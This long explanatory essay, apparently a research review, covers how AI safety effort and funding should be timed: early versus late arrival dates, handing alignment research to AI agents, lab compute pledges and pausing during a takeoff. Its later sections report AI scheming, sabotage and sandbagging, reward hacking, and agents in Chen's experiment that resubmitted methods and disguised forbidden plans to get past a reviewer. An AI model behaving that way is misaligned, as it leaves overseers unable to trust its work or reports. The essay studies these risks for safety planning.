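The argument starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose making AI safe could take anything from 1 to 10,000 units of work, and each tenfold range between those limits is equally likely. Ten units would then be enough with a probability of 25 percent, 100 units with 50 percent and 1,000 units with 75 percent. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, x:

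chance of success = log₁₀(x) / 4

One more unit of work adds about 0.11/x to that chance, where x is all the work that anyone will do before AI arrives. The value of extra work is therefore proportional to 1/x. The next unit adds about one percentage point when x is 10, and about a hundredth of a point when x is 1,000.

This rule holds only if people know very little about how difficult the task is. If researchers knew that it took about 500 units of effort, the first 400 would achieve nothing by themselves, and the next 100 would determine whether the task got done.

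Cotton-Barratt used the rule to compare an extra hour of work on the soon problem (S) with an extra hour on the later problem (L):

value of S work / value of L work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how well today's work on it is aimed, and r is the total work it will have received by the time AI arrives. The later problem is on top in the last ratio because each extra hour is worth less when the total is larger.

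He asked his colleagues for estimates. Their median estimate was that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later (odds of about 18 to 82). They also estimated that work on the soon problem was 1.5 times as well aimed, because people see nearer dangers more clearly, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Together these give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra hour on the soon problem was worth about three times as much as an hour on the later one, even though AI would probably come later.

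### When work attracts more work

That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he built a second model in which the field grows exponentially and early work causes later work. In that model, if someone adds 1 percent to all the work done so far on a problem, the total stays 1 percent higher from then on.

Under the logarithmic rule, a 1 percent increase in total work adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 10 units or 1,000. Decades of further work on the later problem therefore don't reduce the value of earlier work on it, because the earlier work helped to produce the rest. The effect of an hour depends on the percentage it adds to the work done so far. His colleagues' median answer was that the later problem had already received three times as much work as the soon problem, so an hour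 added three times as large a percentage to the soon problem. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the soon problem.

The models disagree because they treat future work by others differently. In the first, that work makes today's work on the later problem less valuable, while in the second, it partly results from today's work. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between them. He thought the second model's assumptions were probably unrealistic and biased towards the later problem, because they require growth to continue until AI arrives. He concluded from the comparison that people preparing for late dates should concentrate on work that attracts attention and more researchers.

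These figures rest on very few estimates. Eight people at the institute estimated the probabilities after a discussion, and each of the other ratios has five estimates, made without discussion. The estimates for total resources ranged from 1.4 to 30. In the first model, combining the lowest estimate for every ratio gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. He took the results as weak support for more work on early dates.

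### Forecasts in 2026

The probability ratio has changed most since 2015. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such forecasts can change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their expected dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Within three months, they had changed their minds because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress.

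Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work. The institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

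Forecasts of arrival dates differ partly because they use different definitions. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s.

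Recent forecasting results favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, had greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts had underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. This is a reason to give the 2050 median less weight, though 18 months of results can't show who will be right about the next 25 years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found none of them especially reliable.

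### The formula with 2026 dates

We can run the first model again with "soon" meaning before 2028. All the inputs except the 35 and 65 percent are illustrative. Suppose the safety field has done 10 units of work so far and will do 3 more in 2027, for a total of 13 by the end of that year. Work on the soon problem is still 1.5 times as well aimed.

The table compares people with different forecasts. Its last two columns show the value of an extra hour on the sooner problem relative to an hour on the later one. One column assumes the field grows by 20 percent a year, and the other assumes it stays at its 2027 size.

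| Chance of AI before 2028 | Otherwise AI arrives at the end of | Field grows 20% a year | Field stays the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2030 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 35% | 2030 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 2038 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 2% | 2050 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

People who think AI is likely before 2028 should favour the soon problem whether or not the safety field keeps growing. If it does keep growing, even someone who gives early AI only a 2 percent chance should favour the soon problem, because the field's total work by 2050 would be about 90 times its total by the end of 2027, and an extra hour on the later problem would hardly matter. If the field stays the same size, the 2050 total is only about six times as large, and for that person an hour on the later problem is worth five times as much as an hour on the soon one. A sceptic about early AI therefore has to forecast the growth of safety research as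 well as the growth of AI.

The calculation uses a single "later" date, although a real forecast covers many. Cotton-Barratt says we should average 1/r over the possible dates, which gives most weight to the dates with the least work. If the later total is equally likely to be 5 or 50 times the soon total, the ratio to use is about 9, not the ordinary average of 27.5.

A more serious problem is lead time. The six-stage safety method described earlier takes at least three years, so an hour spent on it now is worth nothing if AI arrives in 2027. If only a tenth of the extra work could finish in time, every figure in the table would fall to a tenth of its value, and the later problem would be the better choice in every row. The formula supports putting effort into early dates only where somebody has a project short enough to finish in time.

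### How quickly to spend a fund

Cotton-Barratt compared uses for one more hour. A foundation with an endowment also has to choose how much of it to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of that choice. It has a single funder who controls all the money that one community, the effective altruism movement, has set aside for AI risk. The funder buys safety research and influence over AI developers, and invests whatever is left. With the default settings, money M and the stock of research R change as follows:

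change in M per year = return on M − spending on research − spending on influence

change in R per year = (spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03R

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's research budget produces only 23 percent more research that year, so the same money produces more research when it is spread over several years. Spending $100 million in one year produces about 4 units of research, while spending $10 million a year for ten years produces about 20, before allowing for interest and for research that goes out of date. Influence has even steeper diminishing returns. Half of it disappears in about three years, and it costs more as other groups compete for the developers' attention.

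Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of that preparedness. Extra work raises the chance only a little at first, then a lot, then a little again. The best schedule has the highest chance of success, averaged over all the dates when AI might arrive.

Cook and Corlouer guessed that the funder had $4 billion, growing at 20 percent a year at first and eventually at 8.5 percent. The table gives the approximate best share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The problem is "easy" if the chance of success would be 25 percent if AGI arrived immediately, "medium" if it would be 10 percent and "hard" if it would be 4 percent.

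| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AI is near and slower spending if it is far away, because the returns to spending follow an S-shaped curve. A funder who has decades can save enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, where extra spending achieves the most, but one who expects AI within a few years has no time to save.

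Cook and Corlouer concluded that the community should spend at least 5 percent of its capital a year, and up to 35 percent in some cases. They estimated that it was actually spending no more than 3 percent. For the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, they compared $80 million of AI grants in 2021 with a sixth of its $17.8 billion, their guess at the minimum share meant for AI. If the true share was smaller, Open Philanthropy was spending faster than they thought.

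The gain from a better spending schedule varies widely. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the best schedule raises the chance of success by about 39 percent if AGI is due around 2030 and the problem is of medium difficulty, but by less than 2 percent if AGI is due around 2050 and the problem is hard. These gains are relative, so a 39 percent gain would raise a 10 percent chance to about 14 percent. Extra money has diminishing returns in the model, where a fund ten times as large roughly doubles the chance of success, from 32 to 67 percent.

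The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". In a later version, he drew nearly all of them at random from plausible ranges. The best constant spending rate in that version was 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These rates are well below 35 percent but above what the community was spending. They are probably the better guide for a funder who is unsure about the inputs, although Cook described them as preliminary.

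The model also leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer considered probably its greatest weakness. If companies and universities will do most of the work anyway, the funder's schedule makes little difference. The model also assumes that the funder's spending can't delay the arrival of AI, so it omits one possible benefit of influence.

Events soon undermined another input. When Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022, they counted $32.3 billion in the whole community, but $17 billion of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month. Concentrated fortunes are a poor basis for a plan to save money and rely on 20 percent growth, because the money may be lost before it is spent.

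### Why another model gives lower rates

Michael Dickens built a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* Once a decade, a funder decides how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before researchers have done enough, and otherwise the funder can use the remaining money for other good purposes.

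The best plan is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, spend the most in the decades around the median date, and slow down if AGI still hasn't come. If the median date is 2050, spending peaks at 3 percent a year. If it is only ten years away, spending is 5 percent a year for the first decade. Cook and Corlouer's rates for a similar time until AGI are several times higher.

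Much of the gap probably comes from how the models value money left over after AGI. Dickens's model gives that money value, so every dollar spent on safety has a cost even if the world survives. Cook and Corlouer assume that leftover money is worthless to their funder. An earlier draft of Dickens's model made the same assumption and produced far higher spending, which in some conditions used up the whole fund.

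The models also differ on how much a funder can achieve by spending quickly. In Dickens's model, a funder can turn any sum into research at once, so waiting does little damage as long as the money arrives before AGI. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a sudden burst of spending achieves much less, so the funder has to start earlier. Their assumption is more realistic because researchers take a long time to train. Which model treats leftover money more appropriately depends on the funder's purpose. A foundation that also supports global health has other uses for the money, while a fund that exists only to reduce AI risk may have none.

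Dickens agrees with Cook and Corlouer that an earlier expected arrival date calls for faster spending. He also thought it more likely than not that the wider community concerned with humanity's long-term future was spending too slowly.

### Spending most after the likeliest date

Cook and Corlouer also tried a version in which the funder's capacity includes people, skills and trust as well as money. This capacity grows by itself, at 40 percent a year at first and later at 20 percent, and the funder can use it up on direct work that soon goes out of date. The best plan in this version is to do the most direct work after the most likely date for AGI. This suggests that something is wrong with the model, since the largest effort may come too late.

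This is because even the most likely arrival year may have a low probability. Cook and Corlouer assume a distribution of dates with an early peak and a long tail. When the median is 2040, the peak is at about 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived by then is only about 13 percent. The funder gains by waiting as long as capacity grows faster than the yearly chance of arrival falls.

The result follows from the assumptions, but it depends heavily on growth of 20 to 40 percent a year, which few movements maintain for long. The assumed distribution of arrival dates also gives almost no probability to the first few years. Cook and Corlouer accept that a realistic chance of AGI in those years would raise spending at the start.

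Dickens found the same pattern when a reader asked him to apply his model to labour instead of money. If efforts to recruit and train people return 20 percent a year and the median date is 2050, the best plan is to only build capacity until 2050. Anyone who followed that plan would have done no direct research if AGI came in 2045. The plan with the best average result can therefore leave people unprepared for a date that has a substantial probability.

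### Leaving something for late dates

The opposite mistake is to put all the effort into preparing for early dates. If AI then takes decades to arrive, the community will have trained few people, and its methods will be for systems that nobody uses. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. Cotton-Barratt adds that a field that seemed confident of an early date would look silly when the date passed, and might then struggle to get attention for the danger.

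He suspected, though, that embarrassment usually discourages people from preparing for early dates. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for a danger with a 1 percent chance of arriving in that time will almost certainly seem, in hindsight, to have wasted those years.

Some people who expect AI soon still prefer to prepare for late arrival dates, because they think nothing can succeed in the time available. Under the logarithmic rule this is a mistake, since the first units of work are always the most valuable. It can be right if the returns to work follow an S-shaped curve, because a small effort on a very hard problem may then achieve almost nothing. Cook and Corlouer found only occasional cases where this reasoning held. In their example, AGI is expected around 2030 and the chance of success is 0.1 percent if it arrives immediately, but enough preparation within a few decades would raise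 that chance steeply.

Cotton-Barratt suggested a portfolio, with separate efforts for early and late dates instead of a single strategy for both. People preparing for early dates might make specific assumptions about what the first powerful AI will look like, so that they solve at least some cases. People preparing for late dates can take a more general approach and put more resources into recruiting.

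His first formula also shows roughly how to divide effort between early and late dates. Suppose the later problem will receive 100 units of work in total and the soon problem 10. Using the 2015 medians, an extra unit on the soon problem is worth 3.3 times as much as one on the later problem. That advantage shrinks as the soon problem's total grows, and disappears when that total reaches 33. From then on, extra effort should keep the two totals in the ratio of 33 to 100, which is the ratio of the two problems' probabilities, adjusted for how well aimed the work is.

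Dividing by probability is therefore a reasonable rule for the total work each problem receives by its deadline, but a poor one for this year's budget. Most of the work on the later problem is still to come, so the earlier problem should get more than its proportional share of current money until the totals match the probabilities. A small donor can't change the totals much and can give everything to whichever problem others neglect, but a foundation that provides a large part of the field's money has to fund both.

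## Leaving safety research to later AI systems

In the spending models above, people do the later safety research. If AI systems do most of it instead, the case for deferral becomes much stronger. Human work on alignment today would then be a tiny part of the total, and the main task now would be to make sure people can use the AI systems' work safely.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude was already leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and collaborating with people on more than 90 percent, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of it.

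Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labour AI adds to AI research. The estimate starts from METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, so discoveries that make training more efficient must be arriving two to three times as fast. Discoveries require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Later discoveries are also harder to make, so Cotra puts the current increase in labour at about tenfold, but calls this very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up itself ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

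AI labour is also cheap. In an alignment experiment in April 2026, Anthropic paid about $22 an hour for an AI agent's research, including the cost of training models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. At those prices, $10 million buys about 33 working years from people or 227 from agents. An agent's hour may be worth more or less than a person's, but a funder who expects agents to improve has a good reason to save money to spend on them later.

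### Adding to later work or multiplying it

Suppose people do 100 researcher-years of safety work now, and AI systems later do the equivalent of 10,000. If the early work only adds to the total, it makes up about 1 percent of it. If it also makes the later work 10 percent more productive, it adds the equivalent of another 1,000 researcher-years, ten times the amount people did early on.

Early work can have the same effect by making later research more trustworthy. Suppose there is only a 50 percent chance that people can rely on what the AI systems produce. Early work that raises the chance to 60 percent adds 1,000 usable researcher-years on average.

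Both gains depend on how much AI labour goes into safety.

| Later AI labour spent on safety | Share of the total from 100 early researcher-years | Value of making later work 10 percent more productive |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 researcher-years | 1% | 1,000 researcher-years |
| 1,000 researcher-years | 9% | 100 researcher-years |
| 100 researcher-years | 50% | 10 researcher-years |

If 1,000 researcher-years of labour will be available later, doing safety research directly in the early period is as valuable as preparing for AI systems to do it. If less will be available, doing the research directly is better.

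### What the agents needed from people

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on which early work makes later AI research more productive. They asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and saw its score before trying again.

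A score of 0 percent meant a model was no better than before, and 100 percent was perfect. The best methods scored from 26 percent on flattery to 96 percent on *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents relied heavily on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that people had built and checked beforehand. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and when the agents worked towards only one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues see faults that don't yet have a benchmark as a main obstacle, because the agents have no target to work towards. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, so people have to keep replacing them.

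The agents also benefited from earlier research. Their score on flattery fell from 29 to 21 percent when they started without a literature review, although this comparison rests on single runs. Nearly all their methods for addressing flattery followed an approach from a 2023 paper. Early research that seems minor can therefore make later work more productive if it gives agents a good place to start.

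The researchers' ideas for training methods held up less well. The experiment included 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents found something better for all seven faults the researchers' ideas addressed, after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, since only they could learn from each result. Their score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

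Starting the agents from one of the human ideas didn't help either. This counts against the common recommendation that researchers write detailed proposals now for AI systems to carry out later. But the agents had clear scores to guide them. A good proposal may help more when nobody knows how to measure success, and the experiment didn't test that case.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the measured safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full training. This is close to what supporters of deferral propose, which is that each model helps make the next one safe. However, the trial covered only ten faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

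Laboratory results can also fail to carry over to production. In Anthropic's April experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one, and the goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the stronger model's full ability. Two people closed 23 percent of the gap in a week. Nine copies of Claude then closed 97 percent of it in five more days, for about $18,000. The Decoder reported that the gain vanished in production.

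### Three conditions for handing over research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the fifth essay of a series on solving the alignment problem, argues that people can first aim for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and then use it to do the rest of the work of making superintelligence safe. Building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier. Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of taking control from people could do research at this level, so there would probably be a period when AI could do this research and people were still in control.

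People could still fail to use that period well. Carlsmith sets three conditions for success.

People have to be able to tell good alignment research from bad. This is easiest when the goal is to improve a numerical score, and fairly easy in ordinary science, where experiments or proofs can expose mistakes. It is hardest in conceptual research, such as deciding whether an argument for a system's safety covers every important danger. People have to judge such work mainly by thinking about it, and philosophers and political thinkers have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

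Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to improve methods for checking other research. AI systems could help people find errors in other systems' work, although nobody knows how far that help can go. Carlsmith doubts it would let ordinary online workers judge new string theory research. Before handing safety research over to AI systems, people need benchmarks and checking methods that they have tested on work with known errors.

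An AI doing safety research might be *scheming*, which means secretly working towards gaining power while appearing to cooperate. It could then sabotage its results or hold back its best ideas. Developers might avoid this problem because scheming doesn't arise, or because they learn to detect and prevent it. They might also try to get useful research from a scheming system, an option Carlsmith considers quite scary.

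People need some protection against scheming before they delegate much, because they can't rely on a suspect system's assurance that it is safe. Chen and colleagues found that AI agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Sometimes an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts produced a method that the researchers reported, but they note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it might share their faults.

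Anthropic screens its agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026, it screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. The number blocked doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through.

Automated safety research needs computing power, staff, examples of good research and time. Alignment is a young field, with few examples to train AI systems on and few experts to give feedback, so researchers can help now by publishing failed experiments as well as successful ones. AI labour can shorten the steps of a long project, but some steps still can't begin until others are finished. Carlsmith considers restraint in developing stronger AI extremely important because even excellent automated researchers could run out of time.

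Research at the level of the best human experts might not be enough, no matter how much of it is done. In that case, Carlsmith thinks automated research could still produce evidence of the danger and persuade people not to build superintelligence.

### Automating pipelines and automating research

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes two kinds of automation. In *pipeline automation*, people design a process and AI carries it out. For example, people decide what a test for deception should measure, and a model writes and checks thousands of test questions. In *research automation*, AI also chooses the ideas and decides what to try next.

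Hobbhahn thought that people could automate many safety pipelines immediately, but doubted that the AI systems of the time could automate research. One of his proposals is a contest in which one model invents ways to misbehave and another learns to catch it. He expected spending more on such a contest to produce steadily better monitoring. Each new model could replace the old one on the day it is ready, without a long delay to rebuild the process.

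He also expected AI systems as capable as top researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. A tool can still be valuable if it gives safety work a head start of a few months, because that may determine whether one model helps to secure the next.

The agents in Chen's experiment have since moved partway from pipelines to research by choosing their own methods, though people still chose the faults and built the tests. The remaining human role may shrink too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that tested Claude's choice of next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

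### Why capability research may speed up first

Deferral works best if AI speeds up safety research at least as early as it speeds up capability research. But in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times as fast before safety research does.

Wehner scored five areas of capability research and five of safety research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including the length of tasks, the need for original ideas and companies' financial interest. He combined his own scores with those of three AI models and gave the factors different weights. Capability research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21, where a higher score means that AI is likely to speed up the research sooner.

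Weak feedback was the most important reason. A researcher who makes training more efficient can measure the saving, while one who works on alignment theory may not know whether they have made progress. Capability research averages 7.5 for feedback, and safety research averages 3.4. Scheming also counts against safety research, but Wehner reached the same conclusion when he left it out.

Safety research has one large advantage over capability research in the forecast. A shortage of computing power holds it back less, so extra labour should help it more. If Wehner had given this factor twice as much weight, the averages would have been about 6.0 for capability research and 5.9 for safety, so the order is sensitive to a judgement he made after about a week's work. The scores for individual areas also overlap. For example, tests for dangerous capabilities score higher than research on improving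 the first stage of training.

A commenter objected that progress on capabilities may become slower to measure. Researchers may have to let an AI work for a long time to find out whether it can do a week's work well, while many alignment experiments take minutes or hours. This could reduce the advantage of capability research. But Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder safety faults to appear only during work lasting days, so safety research may face the same delay.

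The evidence from 2026 supports Wehner's emphasis on feedback, but it does not show whether safety or capabilities research will speed up first. The agents did very well on safety problems with clear scores, which suggests that better benchmarks could help safety research speed up sooner. METR's finding that progress has doubled is about capabilities, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for safety.

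### When safety costs the most

The amount of safety work developers need to do may also change during development. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) uses *safety tax* to mean roughly the share of investment that must go into safety for a given level of protection. He expects it to be low for the first human-level systems, highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and lower again for much stronger systems.

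The first human-level systems would have few ways to cause a permanent catastrophe. They would struggle to build a secret laboratory or a large power base, and their developers could watch for such attempts. Far stronger systems could be dangerous, but by then earlier AI may have worked out how to build them safely.

The middle period is the most dangerous partly because progress may be most uneven then. AI might do capability research at a superhuman level while safety research still needs people, because capability research has simpler measures of success.

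This pattern partly supports deferral, because people may be able to use early AI researchers fairly safely. But work on the first human-level systems can't wait for the more capable systems that follow, and preparations for the peak have to be ready before it. Cotton-Barratt wants early political work so that companies and countries can agree to accept a high safety tax later.

The expected fall after the peak is less certain. Will Aldred, a commenter, thought that unless developers worked hard to make superintelligence good at philosophy, there was only a 30 or 40 percent chance that it would be good enough to avoid a catastrophe caused by philosophical mistakes. Cotton-Barratt replied that safe design mostly requires a weaker skill, reasoning well about factual questions that people can't yet test. He thought developers could train this skill on questions whose answers they already knew.

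If he is right about the peak, a laboratory that spends enough on safety today may spend far too little two years later. If the share of its resources needed for safety rose from 5 to 40 percent, the laboratory would have to redirect more than a third of its resources just when they could most improve its next model.

### Will laboratories keep their promises?

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to safety research and created a team, Superalignment, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The team lasted less than a year. Fortune (2024), citing about six people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never provided the promised share and that the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

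A later New Yorker report, as summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share of computing power at only 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI has described its pledge as covering AI safety in general, so computing power for other safety teams may count towards it. Most of the public evidence comes from unnamed sources, but they agree that the team received far less than 20 percent.

Quartz reported that one person told Fortune that OpenAI had never made clear whether its pledge meant 20 percent a year for four years or 5 percent a year. A pledge based on the computing power a company already has also becomes a smaller share of the total as that total grows. If the total doubles every year, an amount equal to 5 percent in the first year is about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

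Anthropic reports that safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. If work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so the true share may be higher. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures to shift if laboratories coordinated to slow development. That expectation is weaker than a promise to move a specific share of computing power to safety by a set date.

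Outsiders could check some promises about computing power. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research and plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. But a company could meet its target by relabelling ordinary product improvements as safety work, so evaluators would need to examine the projects as well as the amount of computing power they use.

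As AI becomes more useful, competition makes it harder for companies to keep a promise to reserve it for safety research. Wehner suggests that companies use each new model only for safety research during its first month. If the model makes researchers ten times as productive, capability researchers could lose up to nine months' worth of labour in that month. The loss would be smaller because they could still use the previous model, but a rival that made no such promise would gain ground. Anthropic has argued that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic wants the option of a pause that all sides can verify.

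The think tank IFP proposes agreeing in advance on which kinds of automated AI research would be too risky. Once a company passed the agreed threshold, incentives would encourage it to move resources into safety research or new uses of existing AI. This would be more credible than a voluntary promise if the incentives outweighed the gain from continuing the risky research, which might be hard to arrange during a race.

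A funder can buy some AI labour without relying on any laboratory's promise. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on models whose weights anyone can download, and outside teams could do similar work. But those teams couldn't easily test a company's strongest unreleased models, which may matter most, without its cooperation.

How far a funder should trust the promises depends on the diminishing returns described earlier, under which the value of extra work depends on the percentage it adds to the total. Suppose the field has already done 1,000 researcher-years of safety work, and laboratories later provide 10,000 more using AI. Preparation that makes this AI labour 10 percent more productive raises the total by about 9 percent, while another 100 researcher-years of direct research raises it by about 1 percent. If laboratories provide only 100 researcher-years, preparation adds about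 1 percent and direct research about 9 percent. With these numbers, preparing for AI researchers is the better choice only if laboratories are more likely than not to provide the larger amount.

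## When to pause and learn during a takeoff

A laboratory that keeps its promise to move compute into safety research must still choose when to do it. It can stop improving its models early in the takeoff, while they are weak, or later, when researchers have stronger ones to study. In Li Gan's 2026 model of this choice, pausing at the very start is usually best. Nick Bostrom, using a different model from the same year, recommends moving quickly until the capability exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

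### What a month of pause is worth

Gan treats everything safety researchers have learned as a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard of every later AI model by e^(−S). Hazard halves when S reaches 0.69 and halves again at 1.39. People in Gan's model learn how to make a technology less dangerous, rather than whether it is dangerous, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan inferred a figure from a set of proposals for American regulation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan assumed that this regulation would do as much good as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and calculated how productive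 safety research must be for that to hold. On this assumption, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share of compute adds 0.086 to S, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

The value of pausing for one more month is then

v = mA − w

Here m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of pausing, which is the state hazard of the current model.

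At the start of the takeoff, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only about 0.002 because the first model is not very dangerous. A one-month pause therefore reduces cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. The table applies Gan's equations to later dates.

| Month when the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saved by a month of learning (mA) | Added by standing still (w) | Net saving (v) |
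|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The benefit of pausing shrinks over time for two reasons. Less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the model the laboratory would be holding gets more dangerous. After month 15.9 of 18, the benefit turns negative, because holding the model during the pause adds more risk than the researchers' new knowledge removes.

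The result also depends on what the laboratory does with its chips during the pause. If it moves all its capability research compute into safety, safety's share of compute rises from 5 to 55 percent. Knowledge then grows only 2.16 times as fast, partly because extra compute has diminishing returns and partly because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute. Even so, the first month of pause is worth 0.255 instead of 0.117, and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If the laboratory gives all its compute to customers, learning drops to half its usual speed and pausing stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

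### Pausing at once or waiting for better models

There are good reasons to wait, since stronger models may make safety research more productive and lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan tested both possibilities in a scenario where a laboratory pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety. Afterwards, the laboratory follows its original path exactly a year late. Because its total compute quadrupled during the pause, it needs only a quarter of the compute share it would otherwise have used for capability research.

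| Productivity of safety research by the end of the takeoff | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Probability of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Probability if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

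If knowledge lasts, pausing first is best and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. This holds even if productivity triples, because waiting for the increase leaves earlier advances unprotected. If half the knowledge fades and productivity stays the same, waiting two months lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 0.03 percentage points. The best start moves to month 9.2 only if productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, and even then waiting lowers the probability by only about three points.

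By month 9.2, capability has covered less than a fifth of its range, so nearly all the danger is still ahead. Pausing during the dangerous last few months is not the best choice in any of the four cases.

A slower takeoff leaves more time to wait before pausing. When Gan doubled the takeoff's length to 36 months, pausing first remained best as long as all the knowledge lasted. If half of it faded, the best time to start the pause moved to month 21, for a gain of about one point. If productivity also tripled, the best time moved to month 26, for a gain of about six points.

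The length of the takeoff, the 75 and 40 percent probabilities, and the one-year limit on delay are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the even split between state and step hazard is Gan's illustration. So the results are not evidence that a real pause would remove 60 points of risk.

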